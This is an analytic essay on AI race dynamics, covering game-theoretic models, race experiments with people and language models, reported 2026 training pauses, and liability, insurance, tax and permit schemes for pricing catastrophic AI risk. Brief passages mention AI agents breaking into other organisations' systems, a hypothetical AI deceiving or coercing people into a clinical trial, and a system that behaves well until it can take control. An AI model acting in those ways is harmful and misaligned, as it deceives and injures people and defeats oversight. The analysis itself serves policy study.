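The models so far assume that each player works out its best reply to the others, but people often copy whatever seems to be working for someone else. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between players who learn this way, and Han later helped test a similar race with real people.

### A race in which players copy each other

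Players meet in pairs and compete for a large prize. A safe player advances at speed 1. An unsafe player advances at a higher speed $s$ but has a probability $p$ of a setback that wipes out everything they earned. Over time, players tend to switch to strategies that earn more, and occasionally they try another at random.

Suppose that the prize matters far more than anything the players earn along the way, and that two safe players each earn 1 per unit of time. Two unsafe players finish $s$ times as fast, so each earns $s(1-p)$. An unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half of it and earns $2s(1-p)$, while the safe player gets nothing. Both players are better off safe than unsafe if

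$$p>1-\frac{1}{s}$$

But safe play spreads only if it earns more on average against opponents who are equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires

$$p>1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

If unsafe players are one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. At risks between them, everyone would do better if everyone were safe, but if players copy those who succeed, everyone becomes unsafe. From 33 to 67 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. From 67 to 78 percent, it is a stag hunt, but a player who thinks their opponent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe still does better by being unsafe. At a risk of 70 percent, a player should be safe only if they are at least 82 percent sure that their opponent will be.

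When the risk is below 33 percent, the racers earn more if they all act unsafely, and Han and colleagues warn that safety rules could do harm. But their calculation includes only the racers' gains and losses, and hardly anyone else would accept a 30 percent chance of extinction so that developers could finish sooner.

Which players come to dominate also depends on how far away the prize is. At a risk of 60 percent, unsafe players do if the prize is near, but safe players do if it is so far away that earnings along the way count for more than the prize. A company that expects advanced AI within two years therefore has more reason to cut corners on safety than one that expects it in twenty, even if both think it equally dangerous.

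### People in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an online experiment in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of people play companies in an AI race. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and the players didn't know which round would be the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

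In each round, a safe player also earned 1 point against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe player earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. At the end, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe. Domingos and Han set the maximum at 60 percent for some pairs and 90 percent for others, and later added a group at 10 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had been unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

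In a nine-round race, two players who always play safe earn 59 points each. Two who always play unsafe earn an average of 61 each if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. An evolutionary model of this game predicts that players will almost always play unsafe when the maximum risk is 60 percent and almost never when it is 90 percent.

The 338 people in the analysis behaved differently. They played unsafe about equally often when the risk was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent, although Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that the higher risk would make them more careful. Domingos and Han had also predicted that people who chose riskier gambles in an earlier task would play unsafe more often, but these people were not significantly more likely to do so. The evolutionary model comes close to the results only if a strategy's success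 has little influence on whether people copy it. At the best-fitting values, a player would switch to a strategy that earned 50 points more only about 62 percent of the time.

The response to risk may be weak partly because a single unsafe step is enough to beat a rival who is always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that step carries a risk of only 10 percent and raises the expected payoff from 59 points to 99.

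Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. Most clearly, people responded to their rivals. When the race was level and a player had just been safe, an unsafe choice by the rival raised by 80 to 90 percent the odds that the player would be unsafe next. People who were unsafe in the first round also tended to be unsafe later. Because this analysis came after the main predictions had failed, a new experiment is needed to confirm these patterns.

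The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of being unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When the player had just been unsafe, a lead did not seem to make them more careful. The rules also give a losing player a reason other than fear to play unsafe. The setback affects only players who win or tie, so a player who is certain to lose earns 1.4 points more per round by playing unsafe, at no risk.

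### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were below the human rate, at 22 and 33 percent.

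Play varied much more from person to person than it did between repeated runs of most of the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the games by how they unfolded and found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among people. Every game by Claude Opus 5 followed one of two patterns, both of which began with both players choosing the safe option in the first round. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 percent, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns. A researcher who replaced human players with a language model to save money could therefore match the human average but misrepresent how people's games unfold.

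The best predictor of behavior also differed between models. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the rival's last move, while for GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. One sentence in its instructions describing its company's executive as very willing to take risks had a larger effect than its position in the race. With that sentence, it was unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last.

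It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. The seven models may well do better, but without the same test nobody can tell whether a cautious model was weighing the risk or just preferred the word "safe". The seven models' results are therefore poor evidence of how a model would behave if a company let it make real decisions about development.

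### From a game to a company

The players in the human experiment were strangers who could not talk to each other or sign a contract. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so the game leaves out the externality that makes AI risk a public problem. The share of unsafe choices people made is therefore not evidence of how much risk AI companies take.

The experiment is better evidence about how people respond to each other. Its strongest pattern, that players copy their opponent's last move, is probably real, because players in repeated prisoner's dilemmas tend to do the same. This pattern favours models in which rivals watch and respond to each other, like Fudenberg and Koh's, over models in which each side chooses once. It also suggests that restraint could spread as well as recklessness, which is roughly the assumption behind Anthropic's strategy.

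Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy of adopting practices that rivals will want to copy a "race to the top". When a practice attracts recruits, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and he says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic therefore draws others into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to the top. Rivals who copy each other would join both races, and they can see new models much more easily than careful training.

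### The pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models it meant to release, while it secured its research environments. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at that point. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

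A pure race model, such as Tan's, does not predict these pauses, because a developer that waits gives up the prize and still faces the danger from its rival. But OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company, and another attack could have led to lawsuits, driven away customers and damaged governments' trust in OpenAI. Such private losses deter a developer even in Tan's model, so the pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down to protect anyone else.

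Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

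Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for a delay like this. A leader that faces a high enough hazard should slow down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, and the slowdown should end when its lead runs out. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may have chosen a delay short enough that it would not fall behind. But the theory applies only if the danger comes mainly from the leader's own systems, which is doubtful when several companies are so close together.

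Part of the delay may also benefit the company financially. Amodei's essay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), lists better protection of the model's weights as one of the delay's two main purposes. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who stole them would have the product, so even a company that cared only about profit would spend some time guarding them.

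The six-week delay is small compared with the speed of development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. Even if Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks, a year at the new pace would bring almost 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old one. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). By comparison, the common rule in Gan's model would lengthen the dangerous period by more than four years.

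### Asking for rules that bind everyone

If each company is willing to slow down only a little on its own, it should want a rule that slows everyone down much more. Anthropic's position fits this prediction closely. The company has imposed a 14-day waiting period on itself, during which it won't use a newly trained frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei proposes a law that would make every frontier developer wait at least four times as long, 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model can help to build its successors, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He describes the 14 days as an experiment, so the company may lengthen them.

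The plan Amodei published in September makes a similar distinction. He committed Anthropic to the first step, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, without waiting for anyone else. This step reduces the company's lead very little. The second step, limiting the rate of progress, would reduce it much more, and he made that step depend on coordination among companies with help from governments.

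Altman and Elon Musk, whose company builds the Grok models, endorsed the plan within hours, according to PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*. An endorsement alone doesn't change the payoffs, so it should not affect behavior in a prisoner's dilemma, though it could build trust in a stag hunt. Little visibly changed in the following weeks. Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and two more models in November. But companies train their models well before they release them, so these dates are weak evidence of whether anyone had slowed down.

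UA.News reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. Nvidia sells chips to all the competitors, so it earns more from a longer and more expensive race, whoever wins. Huang's position is predictable from his incentives, but that doesn't make it wrong.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's essay of 30 November. OpenAI wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. It complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, which is the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

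To reduce the problem, OpenAI promised to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures. The proposal also doesn't specify who would verify the thresholds or what would happen to a company that ignored them.

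The two companies' proposals suit different games. If developers are in a stag hunt, shared standards and better information might be enough, as OpenAI's plan assumes, but in a prisoner's dilemma only a penalty would help. Amodei wants a law because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public, as it could in Polborn's model, where the most reckless player determines the danger for everyone.

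### Governments

The models recommend a common rule, but governments have not imposed one. Donald Trump was sceptical of the calls for a slowdown, and his White House Accord is voluntary. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. Companies that want rules for everyone and companies that want none can both sign such an accord without giving up much, so their signatures are not evidence for one model over another.

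The fear of losing to China gives the American government another reason not to slow its own companies. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is an easy step for rivals who distrust each other, because neither has to slow down. It is also a small step, because an agreement to slow down requires each side to know about the other's training runs, and the hotline only covers accidents.

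How much the United States would lose by slowing down alone depends on how much Chinese developers rely on its progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work, for example by training on the outputs of American models. If American companies held back their new models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would wait longer to learn from them. Most race models omit this effect, so they exaggerate how much a leader loses by slowing down when its rivals depend on its progress.

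Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that a slowdown within the United States is not enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead lasts. ChinaTalk's estimates are compatible with his objection, since a 14-month lead could cover a delay of several months but not several years. Lifland still wants the United States to pause, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. This could work in a stag hunt, if the pause convinced China that the United States would keep its side of a deal, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

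### Other reasons to slow down

The companies may also have had motives largely unrelated to the race. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that most business customers don't use the newest models, which cost billions of dollars to train. A slowdown would let developers earn more from their existing models just as they prepare to sell shares. It could also bring regulations that hurt cheaper rivals.

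Anthropic raised about \$81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that the company had already told investors in its October filing about a delay of more than a month. Amodei had also been asking for mandatory safety tests since at least June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These earlier statements weaken the financial explanation that the timing suggests, but they don't rule it out, because companies prepare for a listing long in advance.

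Anthropic's share price rose by almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining a major stock index, so we can't tell from the rise whether investors expected the delay to be profitable.

Fear of lawsuits explains OpenAI's pauses better than it explains Anthropic's proposals. Diario TI reports that under Amodei's plan, companies would remain liable even if they followed the rules. A company that mainly wanted protection from liability would instead ask for a law that made compliance a defence in court.

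The Tech Trenches post argues that the delay is mostly publicity. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough to resume. The post still accepts that something did change, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic has also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. Moving staff costs more than publishing an essay, though a company could also do it to protect its reputation.

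Sincere concern about AI's risks would explain why Anthropic accepted these losses when no incident of its own had forced it to. It might also explain why the company kept a model called Mythos from general release between February and June. Amodei says the delay probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. But in a race, both a sincere company and an insincere one that wanted credit for caution would keep their pauses short and ask for common rules.

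A longer delay would be better evidence. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress on safety by January. Doing so while its rivals kept training would mean giving up more of its lead, which would be hard to explain as a pure race or a wish for publicity. If Anthropic resumes on time, the embedded evaluators could at least report whether its security and alignment had met the higher standard it set for itself.

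## Liability, insurance and taxes as ways to price the risk

Under the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI asked for, a government would tell developers what to do. It could instead make them pay for the danger they create and let them decide how to reduce it. The government would then not need to know which precautions work, but someone would still have to work out how large the danger is.

### What a court can charge

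Liability makes a company pay the people it harms. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. US law already applies strict liability to uncommon activities that remain dangerous however careful people are. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and calls for similar treatment of frontier AI. He argues in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that negligence is very hard to prove against a developer, because the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current law "don't build it" does not count as one.

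Strict liability has a different weakness, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with \$30,000 will treat an accident that does \$100,000 of harm as if it did only \$30,000.

Suppose a company with \$20 billion has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident that does \$100 billion of harm. A precaution that costs \$300 million would halve that chance. It would save society \$1 billion on average, but it would save a strictly liable company only 1 percent of \$20 billion, or \$200 million, so the company would skip it. Under negligence, the company would not be liable if it took the precaution, so its expected liability would fall from \$400 million to zero, which is more than the precaution costs. Shavell shows that negligence generally gives companies with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful.

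However, this works only if the court knows which precaution to expect, and even AI developers often don't know that. A careful company also pays nothing for the remaining 1 percent risk, which costs other people \$1 billion on average, so it may build systems that a social planner would not.

A company's limited assets matter more the larger the accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay \$20 billion in damages. But an accident that killed a million people would cost \$10 trillion at \$10 million a life, more than any company could pay. After extinction there would be no court and nobody to bring a lawsuit, so the threat of being sued gives a developer no reason to avoid causing it.

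### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have gone much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer risked. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some of them become ill. The system is clearly misaligned, and its developer was lucky that this came to light in a clinical trial.

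Suppose the patients suffer \$10 million of harm, and deploying the system also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a \$1,000 trillion loss. The expected loss from the catastrophe is \$1 billion, so the developer would pay \$1.01 billion in all.

If the same system has several victims, Weil divides the punitive damages among them. Each victim receives

$$S=N\cdot\frac{C_P}{C_T}\cdot\frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

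Here $N$ is the expected loss that no court could make the developer pay, \$1 billion in the example. $C_P$ is the victim's own loss, and $C_T$ is the total expected loss for which victims could sue. $E_P$ measures how closely the victim's injury is connected with the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the chance of the catastrophe, $E_P$ is 1, and if they reduce the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth, $E_P$ is 0.2. $E_A$ is the average of $E_P$ for all the injuries.

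Suppose the system causes two injuries of \$10 million each, one from the deception in the trial, with an $E_P$ of 1, and one from an ordinary software fault, with an $E_P$ of 0.2. Punitive damages would be about \$833 million for the deception and \$167 million for the fault. Weil acknowledges that without this weighting, a developer could save money by preventing small accidents while leaving the catastrophic risk almost unchanged.

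The \$1.01 billion is the right amount only if the accident was bound to happen. If the chance was one in ten, a developer deciding whether to deploy would expect to pay only \$100 million in punitive damages for a risk that costs the world \$1 billion. The formula corrects for this if $C_T$ is the loss the developer should have expected beforehand, here \$1 million, which raises the punitive damages to \$10 billion. If the chance was one in a hundred, they rise to \$100 billion, and the developer's limited assets are again a problem. However, Weil suggests estimating $C_T$ from the harm the system has actually done, which would remove the correction. He also accepts that his proposal would work poorly if developers expect few warning accidents. A system that behaves well until it can take control might cause none.

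A jury would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe after hearing experts for both sides. If one expert puts it at one in ten million and the other at one in ten thousand, the damages would be \$100 million by the first estimate and \$100 billion by the second. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil replies that juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average.

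Jury awards that are correct on average would price the risk correctly if developers could pay any award. Suppose the correct award is \$10 billion, but nine juries in ten award nothing and the tenth awards \$100 billion. The average is correct, but a company with \$20 billion would pay only \$2 billion on average. Weil's better reply is that a regulator writing safety rules must also judge how large the danger is, and must know what to do about it. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against a simple limit on speed.

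US law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on injuries that never happened. A legislature could change both rules. The Constitution is a harder obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. In the example, they are a hundred times as large.

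Other legal scholars would give the courts a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung want lawsuits mainly to fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagrees because he thinks liability deals directly with the harm that developers impose on others.

### What insurers add

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. A developer who thinks the danger is imaginary would have to persuade an insurer of that, and the insurer would lose money if the developer was wrong. The developer would also pay premiums before any accident, so its limited assets would matter less.

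The government would have to make this insurance compulsory, because few people would buy it voluntarily. If the person with \$30,000 in Shavell's example bought \$100,000 of cover, 70 percent of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

Insurance makes companies more careful only if the insurer can see what they do. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) considers someone who has \$100,000 and might do \$1 million of harm. Without insurance, lowering the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves this person \$100 on average. With \$500,000 of cover, the same precaution lowers the premium by \$500 if the insurer can observe it. If the insurer can't, the premium stays the same however careful the person is. Paying the premium also leaves the person with less money to lose in an accident, so compulsory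 insurance can then make people less careful.

Insurers could not rely on past claims for AI, because the systems change too quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers test the systems directly, much as they use simulated break-ins to judge computer security. Insurers have done this kind of work before, founding Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

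*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites some discouraging cases, in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. Its author, Cristian Trout, thinks the best arrangement for AI would be a single specialised insurer for catastrophes, preferably a mutual owned by the developers it insures. Developers would then pay for each other's accidents and have a reason to watch each other. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the subject, but his proposal would limit competition among insurers and leave out routine business.

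### Why insurers exclude the largest losses

An insurer can cover many small risks safely if they are independent. Suppose it sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a \$1 million claim. It expects to pay \$100 million a year and will rarely pay more than \$130 million. If all the policies depend on the same AI model, and a single fault in that model would trigger every claim, the average is still \$100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and \$10 billion in about one year in a hundred. It would need far more capital to sell the same policies.

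This worry is realistic. Trout and Koyejo's group reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. Many existing policies cover AI accidents only because nobody thought to exclude them, and insurers have started to add exclusions. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

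The same article estimates that one company can insure at most about \$20 billion, and that all US property and casualty insurers together have about \$1.1 trillion in spare capital. The \$10 trillion accident would cost about nine times that combined capital. If a regulator required cover for the worst harm a system could do, no insurer could sell it for the most dangerous systems, so the requirement would amount to a ban on those systems.

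Insurance costs could also be a problem for less extreme accidents. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could raise these costs so much that the rule hurts the people it is meant to protect.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power companies faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps their liability for a radiation accident at the maximum insurance the industry can get. The Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability, divides the cost into layers, which *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists as at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national cover and €300 million from a group of states.

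*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a similar system for AI. Developers alone would be liable for a catastrophe, even if they had been careful. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance. In the nuclear industry, insurers pool their money and send engineers to inspect the plants. The plant operators also have an organisation that inspects its members. It once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by showing the board and the regulator warnings that the executives had ignored.

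A cap on liability has the same effect on incentives as limited assets. If a developer's liability is capped at \$200 billion, it bears only a tenth of the cost of a \$2 trillion accident. Trout argues that a cap much higher than \$200 billion would make developers build less without making them more careful. Building less is a drawback if AI is worth the risk, but it may be what a planner would want if the danger is high.

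Inspections may also work less well for AI than for reactors. A reactor stays much the same for decades, whereas a developer may replace its best model within months. Engineers also understand large AI models much less than they understand how a reactor can fail.

### Taxing the risk

For disasters that private insurers can't cover, Trout suggests that the government could sell the insurance. In the case of extinction nobody would be left to collect, so the premium would really be a tax. Economists call a tax that charges people for the harm they do to others a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. For a step that raises the probability of extinction by $\Delta p$ and would cost everyone else $L_o$ if it happened, the tax is

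$$t=\Delta p\,L_o$$

If we again value eight billion lives at \$1 million each, the tax on a one-in-a-million risk is \$8 billion, and the tax on a one-in-100-million risk is \$80 million. The tax on the step that adds 0.1 percentage points of risk would be \$8 trillion, which no company could pay, so it would work as a ban. If the step also benefited other people, a planner would subtract those benefits from the tax. Unlike damages, the tax does not depend on a smaller accident happening first or on anyone surviving a large one.

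But the government would have to know $\Delta p$ in advance. Faivre and Cen describe the probability and expected harm of a catastrophe as "inherently speculative". Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, prefers liability for AI because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whereas two AI systems of the same size can pose very different dangers. A court can also learn from how a system failed. He adds that a government able to measure the danger before deployment could simply decide whether to allow the system.

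A government that can't measure the danger could tax something related to it:

- **Computing power** is fairly easy to measure, but developers also need it for safety research. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year, as in the estimate behind the draft treaty, the tax rate would have to triple every year to keep the same charge on that capability.
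- **Capability**, as measured by tests, is closer to the danger. But developers would then save money by making their models do badly on the tests.
- **Tokens**, the pieces of text that a model produces, are easy to count when a company sells them. A tax on sales would miss models that a developer uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face.
- **Profits** are familiar to tax authorities, but taking the same share of profit from every strategy leaves the most profitable strategy unchanged.

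A tax on computing power could include credits for safety research, but companies would then have a reason to label as much of their work as possible "safety research".

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) mention another possibility, a deposit that a developer gets back with interest if its model causes no safety problems for a set period. This resembles the escrow account in Tan's model. The government wouldn't need to estimate each model's risk, but it would have to choose the size of the deposit and a period long enough for problems to appear. A developer could never lose more than its deposit.

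Firms in a race would still compete for the prize under a tax on the externality, so in Gan's model the risk stays far above its level under a common rule, even if each firm counts the whole hazard its research creates for the industry. A tax that also covered the public's losses would slow the firms much more.

### Permits and limits

A government could also use a cap-and-trade system, which limits total emissions and requires each company to hold permits for its share. Companies that can cut their emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare permits to others, so the total falls at the lowest cost.

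Existing permit proposals for AI mostly concern energy use. Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce the computation that companies use to run their models, which would lower emissions and help smaller companies compete. A more efficient company could sell its unused permits. Rewarding efficiency makes sense for emissions, but it can make AI more dangerous, because a developer that needs less computation for each task can build a more capable system with the same chips. Bornstein and Bedi give the example of DeepSeek, which responded to US limits on chip exports by finding more efficient methods.

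Trading permits can also increase the danger, a problem that doesn't arise with carbon dioxide. Ten companies that each train a small model may create much less danger than one company that buys all their permits and trains a model ten times as large. A limit on each training run, like the one in the draft treaty, avoids this because developers can't combine their allowances.

Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 how to tell whether a tax or a limit works better. Suppose that the $x$th unit of computing power is worth either $14-x$ or $6-x$ to a developer, in millions of dollars, and the government doesn't know which. If every unit does \$4 million of expected harm, a tax of \$4 million per unit leads the developer to use 10 units in the first case and 2 in the second, which is what a planner who knew the developer's values would choose. A limit of 6 units would be four too low in the first case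 and four too high in the second.

Suppose instead that the first six units are harmless and any more would cause a catastrophe. A limit of six is right in both cases. A tax would have to be \$8 million a unit to keep the developer from going past six in the first case, but a tax that high would stop the developer from using any in the second. More generally, limits are better than taxes when the harm from an extra unit rises faster than its value to the developer falls.

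In Weitzman's basic model, uncertainty about the size of the harm doesn't favour either a tax or a limit, since the government would set both at the wrong level. The case for limits on AI is therefore that the danger may rise sharply past some level of capability, not simply that the danger is uncertain. Even if it does, a limit has to be on the safe side of that level, and nobody knows where it is.

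### What the laws charge for

Current laws mostly require procedures. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission can fine providers that break the rules up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, more than the \$1.01 billion of damages in the example based on Weil's proposal. But a company that follows the rules pays nothing for the danger that remains, as with negligence.

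California's SB 53, signed in 2025, has much smaller penalties. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and a violation costs at most \$1 million. That gives a company worth \$1 trillion a reason to file the paperwork but little reason to delay a model. The 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow standards of conduct. Although this would not put a price on risk, it could make inspections more trustworthy, which insurers would need.

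Virginia has approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. The tax charges companies for a cost that may fall on others, but it charges the same per kilowatt-hour for training a dangerous model as for storing photographs.

A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have moved away from pricing risk by giving developers a legal defence in some injury cases if a state-approved private body had certified their models. Certification could improve safety if the standards were strict and the certifiers independent. But a certified developer would have less reason to prevent dangers that the standards had missed, and with AI those may be the most serious.

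## Bargaining between states when AI shifts the balance of power

A government can tax its own AI developers or let victims sue them, but nobody can do the same to a state. States bargain with each other instead, and each can fight if it dislikes the terms. If AI is about to make one state much stronger, its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this a preventive war, and their models give fairly exact conditions for it.

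### Why states fight wars that cost both of them

If two governments have a good idea of how a war would end, they could agree on that result beforehand and save themselves the cost of fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes don't. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, such as a territory. The first state would win all of it with probability $p$, and a war would cost the two states $c_1$ and $c_2$. The first state can then expect $p-c_1$ from fighting, and the second can expect $1-p-c_2$. Both prefer a settlement that gives the first state a share $x$ if

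$$p-c_1<x<p+c_2$$

This is the bargaining range. If $p$ is 0.6 and a war would cost each side 0.1, both are better off with any share between 0.5 and 0.7 than with a war. There is always such a range as long as fighting costs something, however unequal the two sides are. Fearon therefore thinks it explains little to say that no world government prevents wars, or that one side expected to gain from fighting. (He leaves aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while their soldiers and citizens pay for it.)

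One obstacle to a peaceful deal is that states keep secrets and have reasons to bluff. Suppose the second state makes the offer and thinks its rival's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. If war would cost each state 0.1, a weak rival would accept 0.3, but a strong one would accept no less than 0.7. Offering 0.7 guarantees peace but leaves the second state only 0.3. Offering 0.3 leaves it 0.7 if the rival is weak and an expected 0.1 from war if the rival is strong, for an average of 0.4. So it makes the low offer and accepts an even chance of war. A strong rival would like to prove its strength first, but a weak one would make the same claims to get the better offer.

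AI could make it even harder for states to prove their military strength to each other. A country can parade its missiles without weakening them, but if it demonstrates a way into its rival's military networks that it found using AI, the rival will close it.

Secrets about strength or aims don't explain every war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) points out that Britain made larger and larger concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. By the summer of 1939 it was much surer, and it fought because it was unwilling to give him what he wanted. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time each side usually knows the other's strength quite well.

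### A rival that will be stronger tomorrow

Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, which a small model can illustrate. Two states divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. The rising state makes the offers, and the winner of a war in the first period gets everything in both periods. The rising state's chance of winning a war is 0.4 in the first period and 0.9 in the second. For now, the model leaves out the cost of fighting.

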